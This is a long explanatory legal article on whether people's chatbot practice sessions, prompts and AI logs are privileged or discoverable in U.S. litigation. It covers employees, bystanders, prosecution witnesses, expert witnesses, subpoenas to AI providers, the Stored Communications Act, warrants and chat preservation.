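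His last message, which repeats the lawyer's advice about the brakes, has a better chance of staying privileged because he shares the lawyer with the company. In *In re Teleglobe* (2007), the Third Circuit explained that a client who shares a lawyer can waive the privilege for communications that concern only himself, but not for those that also concern the other client. The advice about the brakes concerns the company, so even if typing it to a chatbot counts as disclosure, the company can argue that he could not waive its privilege.

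If he has no lawyer, he can't claim attorney-client privilege, but more of the work-product rulings favour him, including *Warner* and *Morgan*. The plaintiffs in those cases were acting as advocates when they used AI, though, and a judge could treat a man practising his answer about the horn differently because he is acting as a witness. An advocate preparing a case would ask "What will the courier's lawyer ask me?", but "I could have it backwards" is evidence about his memory. The remark about the brakes would not be privileged, because the company's lawyer would have been talking to someone who was not a client.

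A self-represented party also receives the other side's confidential documents directly, which creates a risk that most witnesses don't face. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports a 2 December ruling against Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb had sued over a trademark. Tillman had given Codex, an OpenAI program linked to his ChatGPT account, access to Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. The magistrate judge found that he had violated the protective order, which required him to certify certain safeguards in writing first. A party could make the same mistake by giving such a program access to his case folder and asking it what the other side's lawyer is likely to ask.

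### An employee of the company

In the original example, nobody has sued the man, but he works for the company that the courier is suing. A company can talk to its lawyers only through people, and the leading decision on whose communications with those lawyers are privileged is *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, had paid foreign officials to win business. The company's general counsel sent questionnaires to managers abroad and interviewed them and other employees. The tax authorities demanded the answers, and an appeals court held that the privilege covered only the senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice, often called the "control group".

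The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior employees often have the facts a lawyer needs. It upheld the privilege for what employees had told the company's lawyers. The employees had spoken on their superiors' orders about matters within their duties, and they knew that the company wanted legal advice. The Court declined to set a general rule, but most courts now look for these features.

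The warehouse employee's session has almost none of the features that supported privilege in *Upjohn*. He used a chatbot, without anyone telling him to, because he wanted better answers for himself. *Upjohn* would protect his answers about the horn if he gave them to the company's lawyer in an interview, but not if he gave them to ChatGPT on his own.

A request from the company's lawyer could change this. She might tell him to answer a set of questions on the company's enterprise chatbot and send her the log so that she can advise the company about the accident. The log would then resemble the questionnaires in *Upjohn*, and the company could also claim it as work product prepared for a party. If she only suggests that he practise with ChatGPT, the privilege claim remains as weak as the courier's, but the work-product claim is stronger because he would be preparing at a party's request.

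Even a careful request might fail to protect the warehouse employee's conversation, because he was only an eyewitness. In *Samaritan Foundation v. Goodfarb* (1993), a hospital's lawyers had arranged interviews with nurses and a technician who were present during an operation. The Arizona Supreme Court held that the privilege did not cover their accounts, because their own conduct was not in issue. Arizona's legislature later broadened the privilege for civil cases. Illinois still uses the control-group test, which would exclude a warehouse employee. Federal judges hearing injury claims under state law also normally apply that state's privilege rules.

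If nobody asked for the session, the company could argue that he was its agent, because Rule 26(b)(3) protects preparation by a party's representatives, including its agents. He has a closer connection to the lawsuit than the girlfriend in *Shealy* did. But scanning labels as the company's agent doesn't make him its agent when he practises at home, and he may have been thinking more about his own job and reputation than about the company's defence.

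The company's strongest privilege claim is over the sentence about the brake complaints. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), the Supreme Court held that management controls a company's privilege, and in *United States v. Chen* (1996) the Ninth Circuit held that an employee cannot waive it. The *Heppner* footnote on waiver does not directly apply, because Heppner typed in advice from his own lawyers, while the warehouse employee typed in advice that belonged to his employer. The courier could respond that the company failed to protect its own secrets if it let staff discuss them with consumer chatbots.

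The company's control of the privilege can also hurt the employee. If the company decides to blame him, it can waive the privilege and give his answers to the courier. For this reason, company lawyers usually begin an interview with an "Upjohn warning" that they represent the company and not the employee.

An employee's chats can also become evidence against the employer. Marchand and Lawrence (2026), in *AI Legal Watch*, describe *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, a Delaware dispute over a further payment to the former owners of a video game studio. The court found the chatbot exchanges of the buyer's chief executive especially persuasive. Those exchanges were not practice testimony, but under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2)(D), an opponent can generally offer an employee's statement against the company if he made it while employed and it concerned a matter within the scope of his job. To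 bring the log within *Upjohn*, the company would want to argue that the accident fell within the man's duties, but that argument would also help the courier use the man's words against the company.

### A bystander with no stake

Suppose the man drives for an unrelated delivery firm and was scanning his own parcels when he heard the horn. He has nothing to gain from the lawsuit, and his chat log has less protection than a party's.

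Rule 26(b)(3) protects material prepared by or for a party or its representative. The bystander is neither, and he typed the log for himself. In *In re California Public Utilities Commission* (1989), the Ninth Circuit refused to let a state agency withhold documents under the rule because the agency was not a party to the lawsuit. If the rule does not cover an agency with its own lawyers, an eyewitness with a phone will find it hard to argue that it covers him.

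Limiting work-product protection to parties fits the doctrine's purpose, because a bystander has no case to prepare. The argument for protecting him anyway is that he too needs room to think before testifying, and that it seems unfair to expose his private doubts while protecting those of the people seeking money. Some trial judges have looked past the rule's wording to the purposes described in *Hickman v. Taylor* and protected non-parties, but mainly ones such as prosecutors' offices, which had prepared for their own litigation. Extending those decisions to a neutral eyewitness would be a large step.

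A lawyer's involvement could bring the log within the rule. If the company's lawyer asks the bystander to practise with the chatbot and send her the log, he has prepared it for a party, and the company can claim protection. But the courier's lawyer can then ask why a supposedly neutral witness was practising for the company.

Attorney-client privilege, by contrast, does not require the witness to be a party. The bystander could hire his own lawyer and speak to her in confidence, although few people would pay a lawyer to help them describe an accident they saw. Without a lawyer, he can still ask the judge for a protective order under Rule 26(c), which is open to any person whose information a party seeks. The judge could limit disclosure to messages about the accident, or refuse it if the log adds little to his testimony. The judge would base such an order on relevance, burden and privacy,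 and would have more discretion over it than over a valid claim of privilege.

If an employee says, "The company's lawyer told me not to bring up the brake complaints," the remark may record privileged advice. If the bystander says it, no privilege would cover it, and it could be evidence of professional misconduct by the lawyer. Rule 3.4(f) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which many states have adopted in some form, lets a lawyer ask a client's employee not to volunteer information to the other side if this is unlikely to harm the employee, but it generally doesn't allow the same request to a stranger.

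### A prosecution witness

Suppose federal prosecutors charge the company with lying to safety inspectors about the accident, and call the employee to describe what he saw and heard. In a criminal trial, the main question is whether the prosecutors must give the defence any copy they have of his chats, rather than whether he can refuse to hand them over.

Congress passed the Jencks Act in 1957, shortly after the Supreme Court ruled in *Jencks v. United States* that a defendant was entitled to see reports that prosecution witnesses had made to the FBI. Under the Act, once a government witness has testified, the defence can demand any statement of his that the government possesses and that relates to his testimony. Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 26.2 contains much the same procedure and extends it to defence witnesses other than the defendant. If the company's lawyer called the employee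 instead, she would have to give the prosecutors any such statement she held. If the side that called a witness disobeys an order to produce a statement, the judge must strike his testimony, and may have to declare a mistrial if it was the government that disobeyed.

Rule 26.2 defines a statement as a written statement that the witness "makes and signs, or otherwise adopts or approves", a substantially verbatim recording of something he said, or his grand jury testimony. The witness need not have made the statement to an investigator. There is a good argument that the employee's prompts are written statements, because he composed and sent them himself. A prosecutor might object that he was only thinking aloud and had not approved his words as an account of the accident. That objection is weak for his opening message, which describes what happened, but stronger for the answers he gave while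 role-playing. If he practised by voice, a saved recording or close transcript could qualify as a substantially verbatim recording.

The chatbot's answers do not automatically count as the employee's statements. In *Palermo v. United States* (1959), the Supreme Court said it would be unfair to impeach a witness with words that were the product of an investigator's selection and interpretation. But in *Goldberg v. United States* (1976), it held that a prosecutor's notes can be a witness's statement if the witness approved them. The chatbot wrote "The horn sounded first. Then the forklift hit him," and the employee replied, "Much better, I'll say that." Under the reasoning in *Goldberg*, that reply could make the chatbot's words his own statement, while a suggested answer that he ignored would remain the chatbot's.

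The government must also possess the log. Courts generally ask whether prosecutors or the agencies working with them have it, so a chat that exists only in the employee's account would not qualify. The Jencks Act does not require prosecutors to collect it. But if he lets an investigator copy his whole phone to preserve a video of the accident, and the copy includes screenshots of the practice session, the defence can argue that the government has possessed the screenshots ever since, even if nobody opened them.

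Prosecutors have a separate constitutional duty to disclose evidence that helps the defence. *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) established the duty, and *Giglio v. United States* (1972) applied it to evidence that undermines a prosecution witness's credibility. Under *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), prosecutors must also find out about favourable evidence known to the police and others working on the case. The duty applies in state and federal prosecutions and is not limited to the witness's own statements. It could cover a chatbot's suggested answers, even if the witness never approved them, and an investigator's knowledge that the witness had practised with a chatbot.

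A failure to disclose violates the Constitution only if the evidence was material, meaning there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. The employee's "I could have it backwards" might meet that standard if the case depended on the horn and he was the only person who heard it. If a camera had recorded the accident, the statement probably would not.

Privilege can still protect part of a log that the prosecutors have to produce. Under Rule 26.2, if the side calling the witness claims that a statement contains privileged or unrelated material, the judge reads it privately and removes those passages. Here the company, as defendant, would hold any privilege in its lawyer's advice about the brakes. It would want the rest of the log for cross-examination but would argue that the prosecutors should never have read the sentence about that advice.

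### A retained expert

Suppose the company retains an engineer as an expert witness to say whether the courier had time to react to the horn. He pastes the employee's account, including the employee's doubts, into the chatbot and asks it to cross-examine him about it. The chatbot suggests the sentence "The horn sounded first," and he decides to use it. Because the engineer did not see the accident, the account is not his own memory, as it was for the employee, but information on which he may base an opinion. Federal rules require much more disclosure about such information.

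A retained expert must provide a signed report giving his opinions, "the basis and reasons for them" and the "facts or data considered" in forming them. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026), a law firm's article, explains that amendments in 2010 narrowed the last requirement from "data or other information". The drafters thought that routine demands for draft reports and lawyers' messages raised costs and led lawyers and experts to hide their communications. They protected drafts and most communications between the expert and the lawyer who retained him, but told courts to read "facts or data" broadly, to include anything with "factual ingredients".

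Some appeals courts treat these protections as the only ones available for an expert's own preparation. In two cases involving the Republic of Ecuador, *Bjorkman* and *Hinchee*, the Tenth and Eleventh Circuits refused to apply the general work-product rule to experts' materials. *Hinchee* concerned an expert's own notes and his messages to people other than lawyers. On that view, a party can withhold its own practice session but can't withhold its expert's merely because the expert was preparing for litigation.

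The engineer's log contains factual material, including the pasted account and possibly a summary or calculation by the chatbot. This material can be subject to disclosure even if he didn't rely on it. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck, courts commonly treat an expert as having considered whatever he received, read or wrote in connection with his opinion, and the side resisting disclosure generally has to prove otherwise. If the engineer's report assumes that the horn came first, the company can't withhold the employee's doubt by showing that the engineer chose to disregard it.

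Rule 26(b)(4)(B) protects drafts in any form, and courts have protected notes and charts that an expert prepared for inclusion in his report. Scarinci Hollenbeck argues that a chatbot's version of a report could also be a protected draft, if the expert participated substantially and did not merely sign conclusions that the chatbot supplied. The firm reasons from *McCoy v. GEICO*, in which a New Jersey federal court accepted that a lawyer may put an expert's views into writing. The argument is plausible for a chat in which the engineer asks for clearer wording of a paragraph he has written. But a mock cross-examination is not a preliminary version of a report, so the rule would not cover most of his practice session.

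Rule 26(b)(4)(C), which protects an expert's communications with counsel, fits a chat even less well, because the chatbot is not the company's lawyer. The rule protects a list of likely questions that the lawyer emails to the engineer, but not the same list from ChatGPT. Even in the lawyer's email, it does not protect anything about the engineer's pay, facts she supplied that he considered, or assumptions she supplied that he relied on. The rule also covers only experts who must provide a report, which usually excludes a doctor who treated the courier and testifies about her injuries.

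For an expert witness, the timing of the session may matter most. Any facts in a chat before the report may help form his opinion. Practice after he serves the report can't have shaped the opinions in it, so it should normally fall outside the duty to disclose the facts he considered. The opponent can still request the log as relevant evidence, and a court following *Hinchee* would not let the general work-product rule block that request.

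The Nevada ruling of September 2026, which protected an expert's use of ChatGPT to anticipate deposition questions, helps experts but is not secure, because the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Nevada, agreed with *Bjorkman* and *Hinchee* in *Republic of Ecuador v. Mackay* (2014). The ruling is easier to defend if the outline listed only questions the expert feared, since such a list need not contain any facts behind the expert's opinion. It would be harder to defend if ChatGPT had rewritten the expert's answers.

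Expert witnesses sometimes disclose their chatbot conversations without a court order. The expert in the Texas case against 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition without one, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026).

### Naomi Oreskes's prompts

The most developed dispute over an expert's prompts comes from *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a federal case in Connecticut. The foundation (CLF), an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven. It retained Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, as an expert. Shell had handed over a large collection of documents, and her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out potentially relevant ones. Twigger (2026), in *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures*, reports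 that Oreskes called the AI "a sieve" at her deposition. CLF had already told Shell that nobody had saved the experimental prompts.

On 18 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Farrish ordered CLF to disclose any AI prompts or queries that Oreskes or her team used to produce her report. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (2026) reproduces most of his reasoning. He held that an expert's method is "fair ground for discovery" and that narrowing down Shell's documents was part of Oreskes's method.

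CLF cited the parties' agreement not to seek each other's expert notes, drafts or communications from the drafting process. Farrish replied that an agreement must be "quite clear" to block relevant discovery, and that prompts were not clearly "notes". CLF also said that Oreskes had used only "search terms", all of which it had produced. Farrish doubted this because Kaurov had referred to prompts in a sworn declaration. If CLF searched diligently and found nothing more, it had to say so in a signed response, and could face sanctions if that was untrue.

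The district judge suspended the order in June while he considered CLF's objections. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Court Orders Disclosure Of Expert Witness's AI Prompts*, CLF argued that Farrish should have applied the narrower duty to disclose facts or data the expert considered, not the broad relevance test. CLF also said that Shell had never served formal requests, and that the only precedent Farrish cited did not concern experts. Shell answered that AI was not entitled to "special, unwritten discovery rules", according to eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can't Delay* (2026).

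Mayer Brown said the order rested on thin precedent and worried that it could expose any step of an expert's work that involved AI, even if the expert never considered the output. The firm suggested that prompts might be more like keyword searches or messages between an expert and a research assistant. The comparison with an assistant does not help CLF much, because *Hinchee* gives no general protection to an expert's messages to non-lawyers. Shell also had a practical reason to want the prompts. If the AI wrongly filtered out a document, Oreskes would never have seen it, so questioning her about the documents she did read could not reveal what was missing.

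District Judge Oliver rejected all of CLF's objections on 20 November 2026 and gave CLF until 18 December to comply. Twigger reports that the judge added another ground for the order, which is that prompts an expert's team uses to decide which documents she will review are part of "the basis" for her opinions and so must be disclosed with her report.

This ground goes further than Farrish's. The opponent has to ask for prompts that are only relevant to an expert's method, but if the prompts are part of the basis for her opinions, her side must disclose them without a request. Under Rule 37(c)(1), a judge can exclude evidence that a party wrongly failed to disclose. An expert who doesn't save her prompts may therefore be unable to provide a complete report. The decision gives opposing lawyers a reason to ask every expert whether AI selected the material.

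The ruling does not cover every practice session. Oreskes's prompts influenced what she read before she formed her opinions. If the engineer has finished his report and only practises difficult questions, the chatbot has not selected his evidence or supplied a reason for his conclusion. But the session might affect his opinion. Suppose he wrote that the horn "probably" gave the courier time to react, and after practising with the chatbot he testifies that it "certainly" did. The company's opponent could argue that the chat is part of the basis for the stronger opinion, and the company would need another explanation for the change. The Initial Report's *Supplemental · No. 03* (2026) notes that Farrish's order also left undecided whether lawyers' prompts or prompts about litigation strategy would have to be disclosed.

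Parties can try to settle these questions in advance. Duane Morris' *Protecting AI Work Product Without Blocking Expert Discovery* (2026) describes an order that the same Connecticut court entered on 4 November in *Air-Evac v. Aetna*, at the parties' request. The order treats prompts, outputs and logs as work product, expressly including those that experts create. It is much clearer than the agreement in CLF's case, which did not mention AI. But experts must still make the disclosures that accompany their reports, and sixteen days later Oliver held that those disclosures include prompts of the kind Oreskes's team used. An expert under the *Air-Evac* order could probably keep a mock cross-examination private, but not the prompts she used to choose her documents.

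## How opposing counsel can get the chats

The side that calls an expert witness may have to disclose some of the expert's prompts along with the report. It has no similar duty for other witnesses, so an opponent usually learns about a practice session by asking the witness. In the courier's lawsuit, the company's lawyer will question her under oath, and her own lawyer will question the warehouse employee. Each lawyer can then demand the chat log from the person who typed the prompts or, with much more difficulty, from the company that runs the chatbot.

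### Questions at the deposition

Tyson & Mendes recommend asking a witness about AI tools at the deposition. The witness's answers, once on the record, also support a later demand for the chats, because they make it harder for the witness to dismiss that demand as a fishing expedition.

The courier's lawyer might begin by asking the employee, "Did you use any AI tool to get ready for today?" If he says yes, she can ask whose account he used, whether anyone told him to practise, whether he uploaded documents, who else has seen the chat and whether it still exists. His answers affect the later dispute. If the company's lawyer told him to practise, for example, the company has a better claim to work-product protection, but the jury may see him as less independent.

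The witness will usually have to answer these questions even if the chat itself is protected. Attorney-client privilege covers what a client and lawyer said to each other, but an opponent can still ask whether and when they met. Tyson & Mendes cite *Mitchell v. Superior Court*, a 1984 California Supreme Court decision, for the related point that a client doesn't waive privilege merely by disclosing that a consultation took place. Federal procedure also requires anyone who withholds a document as protected to describe it, so the other side will learn that it exists.

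Judges have taken the same approach to AI tools. In *Morgan*, the plaintiff had to name any tool he had used with confidential documents. Roth and Wexler point out that V2X had asked only for the tool's name, so the judge's broader statements about work product were arguably unnecessary to her decision. That makes *Morgan* stronger authority for disclosing the name of a tool than for protecting the chats.

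Opposing counsel can ask whether a witness used a chatbot to practise for the deposition, but a question about what the witness typed, such as "What did you tell ChatGPT about the horn?", is objectionable if the chat is protected. "Which topics did you practise?" is harder to classify because a list of topics can reveal what the witness or a lawyer fears.

Under Rule 30(c)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer may tell a witness not to answer only to preserve a privilege, to enforce a limit the court has set, or to ask the court to stop abusive questioning. The lawyer can object on other grounds, such as relevance, but the witness still answers. The company's lawyer could therefore tell the employee not to answer a question about her advice on the brakes, but she could not tell him not to answer whether he had used ChatGPT if her only objection was relevance.

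An objection to questions about the chat doesn't prevent questions about the accident. If the employee says he reread the chat to refresh his memory, Federal Rule of Evidence 612 may give the courier's lawyer another way to get it.

### A written request to a party

Under Rule 34, one party can require another to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", normally within 30 days. The courier can't avoid the request by saying her chats are on OpenAI's servers, because she can log in and download them. The company also controls the chats in its own enterprise account. Courts disagree about when an employer controls material in an employee's personal account, so the courier's lawyer may need to demand the warehouse employee's log from him directly.

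Discovery covers only unprotected material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court considers what is at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit.

A broad demand can fail, as OpenAI's did in the copyright litigation against it. OpenAI wanted *The New York Times* to produce logs of the newspaper's own use of generative AI. Susskind (2026), in *Discoverability of AI Data*, reports that the newspaper would have had to review more than 80,000 log entries. Magistrate Judge Wang put the work at more than 1,300 hours and the cost of the privilege review at more than $1 million. She found the logs irrelevant to the central issue and said that producing them would have been disproportionate even if they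 were relevant.

A witness with one hour of practice can't make the same argument about cost. She would have a better objection to a request for "all documents concerning your use of AI", because it would cover her recipes, medical questions and messages about a breakup. The company could avoid most of that objection by asking for "messages from the date of the accident to the date of your deposition in which you described the accident or asked how to answer questions about it". Those messages concern her memory and credibility, and she can search for them in a few minutes.

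Tyson & Mendes recommend this kind of limit on dates, topics and platforms, but their sample request is broader than their advice. It has the party ask the chatbot to prepare an "audit report" of every conversation related to the lawsuit, sorted into categories. One category includes "communications with counsel", which invites a privilege objection. Their prompt includes an instruction not to invent timestamps or content, but the chatbot may still miss conversations or summarise them wrongly. The report would also be a new document, and Rule 34 generally requires a party to produce only existing ones. An export of the original messages would be more reliable and easier to authenticate.

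### A subpoena to a witness outside the lawsuit

The warehouse employee is not a party, so a Rule 34 request doesn't apply to him. The courier's lawyer would instead serve him with a Rule 45 subpoena, which can order him to testify and bring documents. She must notify the other parties before she serves a subpoena for documents, and take reasonable steps to avoid imposing an undue burden on him.

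The employee can send a written objection within 14 days, or sooner if the subpoena sets an earlier deadline. After that, he doesn't have to produce the documents unless the courier's lawyer gets a court order. He or the company can also ask the court to quash (cancel) all or part of the subpoena. The company would have a strong reason to do this for the message about the brake complaints, because any privilege in its lawyer's advice belongs to the company.

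State procedure can differ. New York Civil Practice (2025), a blog on that state's procedure, quotes the three steps that an appeals court set out in *Dorman v. Luva of NY* for subpoenas to non-parties. The party who served the subpoena must first show that it told the non-party why it wants the material. The person opposing the subpoena must then show that the material is irrelevant, or that the search will obviously produce nothing legitimate. If they do, the party who served the subpoena must show that what it seeks is "material and necessary" to the case.

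New York also requires a party that subpoenas documents from a non-party to serve a copy of the subpoena on the other parties at the same time. *Davenport v Evergreen Ct. Home for Adults SP LLC* explains that this gives them a chance to object before anyone produces the documents. The judge in that case was not persuaded that failure to serve the other parties at the same time required quashing the subpoena by itself, because the objecting parties had gone to court well before any production.

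### From the privilege log to the judge's order

A party who withholds a chat as protected must say so and describe it in enough detail for the other side to assess the claim. Lawyers usually put these descriptions in a privilege log, which is a list of withheld documents. An entry for the courier's Sunday session might include the date, the tool, her name as the user, the purpose "preparation for a meeting with counsel", and the protection she claims. The lawyer should also state whether anyone else received a copy.

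The description "AI conversation, privileged" would be too vague, while "Questions about whether I was looking at my phone" would reveal too much. A judge may treat a seriously inadequate description as a waiver. Long chats are harder to describe because one conversation can contain an account of the accident, a lawyer's advice and a question about dinner. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026), a law firm's article, recommends separate accounts for litigation and ordinary business. Separate conversations would help the courier for the same reason. Since December 2025, the federal rules have required parties to discuss early in a case how they will describe withheld material, so they can try to agree then on whether one entry can cover a whole session.

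If the other side still objects, the lawyers normally have to try to agree before asking the court to compel production. The judge may then read the chat in private (*in camera* review), as the Texas judge did in *Tate*. Private review is especially useful when the chat is a rehearsal, because a general description can't show which parts are the witness's own account and which parts the chatbot suggested.

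After the review, the judge can uphold the whole claim, order production of the full chat, or order production of only part of it. The order can also bar the company from showing the chat to anyone outside the case. If a magistrate judge makes the order, the losing side generally has 14 days to object to the district judge. A party who disobeys the order can face sanctions ranging from paying the other side's costs to losing the case.

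### Why a civil subpoena to the provider usually fails

A lawyer who distrusts the witness's search might prefer to get the chats from OpenAI. The main obstacle is the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law. It bars companies that offer certain communication, storage or processing services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' communications, with some exceptions. The user's consent is one, but a civil subpoena isn't. Tyson & Mendes call such subpoenas "a dead end for content", at least initially.

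The Act doesn't mention chatbots. It covers "electronic communication services", which let users send or receive electronic communications, and "remote computing services", which store or process data for the public. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that chatbot companies fit at least one of these categories. She argues that typing to a program can count as communication because courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though the recipient is a computer. Courts have also treated search queries as contents under the Act, and she thinks the same reasoning covers prompts and outputs.

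Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that panellists at a 2026 conference agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots, but acknowledged that its outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree.

The providers' use of chats for training may be a more serious problem for this argument. The Act protects contents held by a remote computing service only if the provider isn't authorised to access them for purposes other than storage or processing, and a company that trains its models on chats arguably has that authority. In 2024, a California appeals court used similar reasoning to hold that the Act did not stop Snap and Meta from giving a murder victim's messages to the man accused of killing him, though the California Supreme Court then agreed to review the case. If courts apply this reasoning to chatbots, opting out of training could affect whether the Act applies as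 well as whether the chat is confidential. A provider could still rely on the part of the Act that covers communication services, but courts disagree about how that part applies to messages that stay on a server after delivery.

Where the Act applies, it can also protect copies that users can no longer see. Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., concluded that the Act barred Meta from disclosing the contents of accounts, posts and communications that Meta had deleted. By that reasoning, a civil litigant would not be entitled to get a deleted rehearsal from OpenAI merely because the company still had a copy.

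The Act does let a provider give civil litigants records that don't reveal contents, such as the name on an account and the times of logins. A subpoena might therefore show that the courier used ChatGPT for an hour the night before her deposition, but not what she typed. To get the text of the chats, her opponent would normally need a court order requiring her to download it herself or consent to OpenAI disclosing it.

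### The Nassau County subpoena to OpenAI

In *Assini v Hayward* (Fischer, 2026), a New York trial court dealt with a civil subpoena to OpenAI, which was not a party. The plaintiffs wanted material from the accounts of John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer. They asked for the prompts, uploads and outputs he had used to prepare "filings, motions, sworn statements, or communications" sent to them or the court. They also asked for every chat that mentioned the plaintiffs, the lending company at the centre of the dispute, or the claims and defences in the case.

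Recchio challenged the subpoena in two applications. The judge denied one because he had not proved that he had served it as the court required. She granted the other on 4 June 2026 and quashed the original and amended subpoenas. The plaintiffs had relied on *Heppner*, but she found *Morgan* more persuasive because it concerned a civil litigant using AI to prepare his own case.

The decision therefore rests on Recchio's protection for litigation preparation. The judge didn't discuss the Stored Communications Act or hold that a civil litigant can never subpoena OpenAI. Under her order, OpenAI didn't have to produce records "unless a further court order should issue".

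Her reasoning is brief for such a broad result. She stated that New York protects material "prepared solely in anticipation of litigation", but she didn't examine whether every chat mentioning the plaintiffs fit that description. Some could have concerned ordinary business. Recchio had asked her to narrow the subpoena if she would not quash it, so she could have protected his preparation without blocking everything else.

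*Assini* is more relevant to testimony than most chatbot rulings because it refers to sworn statements, and asking ChatGPT to strengthen a sworn statement is close to practising an answer. But the judge did not discuss sworn statements separately, and she relied on reasoning about people who represent themselves. The decision would give the represented courier some support and the warehouse employee very little, because the employee has no case of his own to prepare.

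### Criminal warrants and *United States v. Kim*

Investigators can use a search warrant, which civil litigants cannot. They must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what they may search for. The Stored Communications Act lets providers hand over the contents of communications in response to a warrant. Agents can also search a home without involving the provider, which is how they found Heppner's Claude documents.

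According to Pfefferkorn, OpenAI's policy is to give users' content to law enforcement only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". She describes the policy of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, as more ambiguous because it also mentions subpoenas and court orders. Requests to OpenAI must also "unambiguously identify the user account(s)" involved (Stanford CIS, 2025). In a 2025 investigation, however, Homeland Security agents started with prompts that a suspect had shared and used them to identify his account. heise online's *Precedent* reports that they demanded his other conversations, names, addresses and payment data.

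In *United States v. Kim*, prosecutors wanted OpenAI to produce the ChatGPT prompts of Richard Kim, a former chief executive charged with defrauding investors in his company, Zero Edge. Lee (2026) calls the demand a subpoena in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*, but he quotes the judge's order, which calls it a warrant. The difference matters because a civil litigant can't get a warrant.

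On 15 June 2026, Kim's lawyers asked the court to quash the demand. They argued that it was too broad, covered the wrong dates, and would reveal work product and the substance of his conversations with them. Judge Schofield told OpenAI the same day not to respond until she had ruled. A week later, she denied the privilege challenge.

Her ruling was typical. According to a 2025 decision that Roth and Wexler cite, courts have "uniformly rejected" privilege challenges that users bring to this kind of warrant before investigators carry it out. One reason is that a judge often can't tell which messages are privileged before anyone has collected them.

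A defendant can still seek protection after the seizure. A court may appoint an independent lawyer to sort the material, or require a filter team of government lawyers and agents who aren't working on the prosecution to remove privileged messages before prosecutors see the material. Defence lawyers may distrust a filter team because its members work for the government. If Kim had practised his testimony in those chats, his lawyers could claim protection for particular messages during this review.

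*Kim* and *Assini* both concerned demands to OpenAI in June 2026, but they are consistent because a judge can protect a litigant's preparation from a civil subpoena and still let investigators collect similar chats under a warrant.

It is unclear how often authorities obtain chats. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), summarising a *Washington Post* article, reports that the newspaper found 12 court cases over two years in which chatbot logs appeared. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to authorities in the second half of 2025, more than four times as many as a year earlier. That figure excludes chats police read on people's phones. Michael Price, of a criminal defence lawyers' association, told the newspaper that most people let police search their phones when asked, although they can generally refuse unless the police have a warrant.

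### Millions of logs in the copyright litigation

OpenAI has had to produce far more chats as a defendant than *Assini* would have required of it as a non-party. News organisations and authors accuse it of training its models on their work without permission. They asked for logs of users' conversations, and OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million. It later tried to produce only the conversations that matched search terms related to the plaintiffs' works.

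Judge Wang rejected that limit. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* explains that even conversations that did not reproduce the plaintiffs' works could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. District Judge Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. Tyson & Mendes report that he considered users' privacy adequately protected because OpenAI would remove identifying information, only lawyers could see the logs, and the sample was a small part of the tens of billions OpenAI held.

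In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI litigation, she told the parties to agree on a way to remove identifying information from these as well. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI had generated these logs before it introduced a filter to stop its models from repeating protected books and articles.

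The orders show that a court can make a provider produce complete conversations from people outside the lawsuit, but they would not help the courier's lawyer much. The plaintiffs wanted to know how ChatGPT behaved across many conversations and did not need to know who had typed them, whereas the courier's lawyer needs one employee's chat and has to prove that the employee wrote it. The judges also decided the dispute under ordinary rules of relevance and proportionality, so the orders are weak authority for using a subpoena to get around the Stored Communications Act.

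### Preserving chats before anyone asks

A party must take reasonable steps to keep relevant material once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. The courier's duty could begin the day she decides to sue, long before the company requests anything. The company's duty could begin the day of the accident, if the injury is serious enough to make a claim likely. Susskind advises lawyers to expressly mention chat histories in litigation hold letters, which tell clients and their staff what to keep.

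The courier should keep even the chats she thinks are protected. A judge may disagree with her, or may find that the company has a substantial need for them. She can save the chats and still claim that they are protected.

By default, Gemini automatically deletes chats after 18 months, so a description of an accident typed soon after it happened could be gone before trial, even if the user never deleted it. A party who expects a lawsuit should change that setting or export the chats.

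The duty to preserve is harder to apply to temporary chats. It doesn't normally require anyone to create a record, so a witness who practises aloud with a friend doesn't have to film the session. But a temporary chat is a written record for as long as it exists. A court could ask why a party chose a disappearing format after the dispute began, especially if she normally used ordinary chats. She could reply that she wanted to protect her privacy or keep her preparation confidential.

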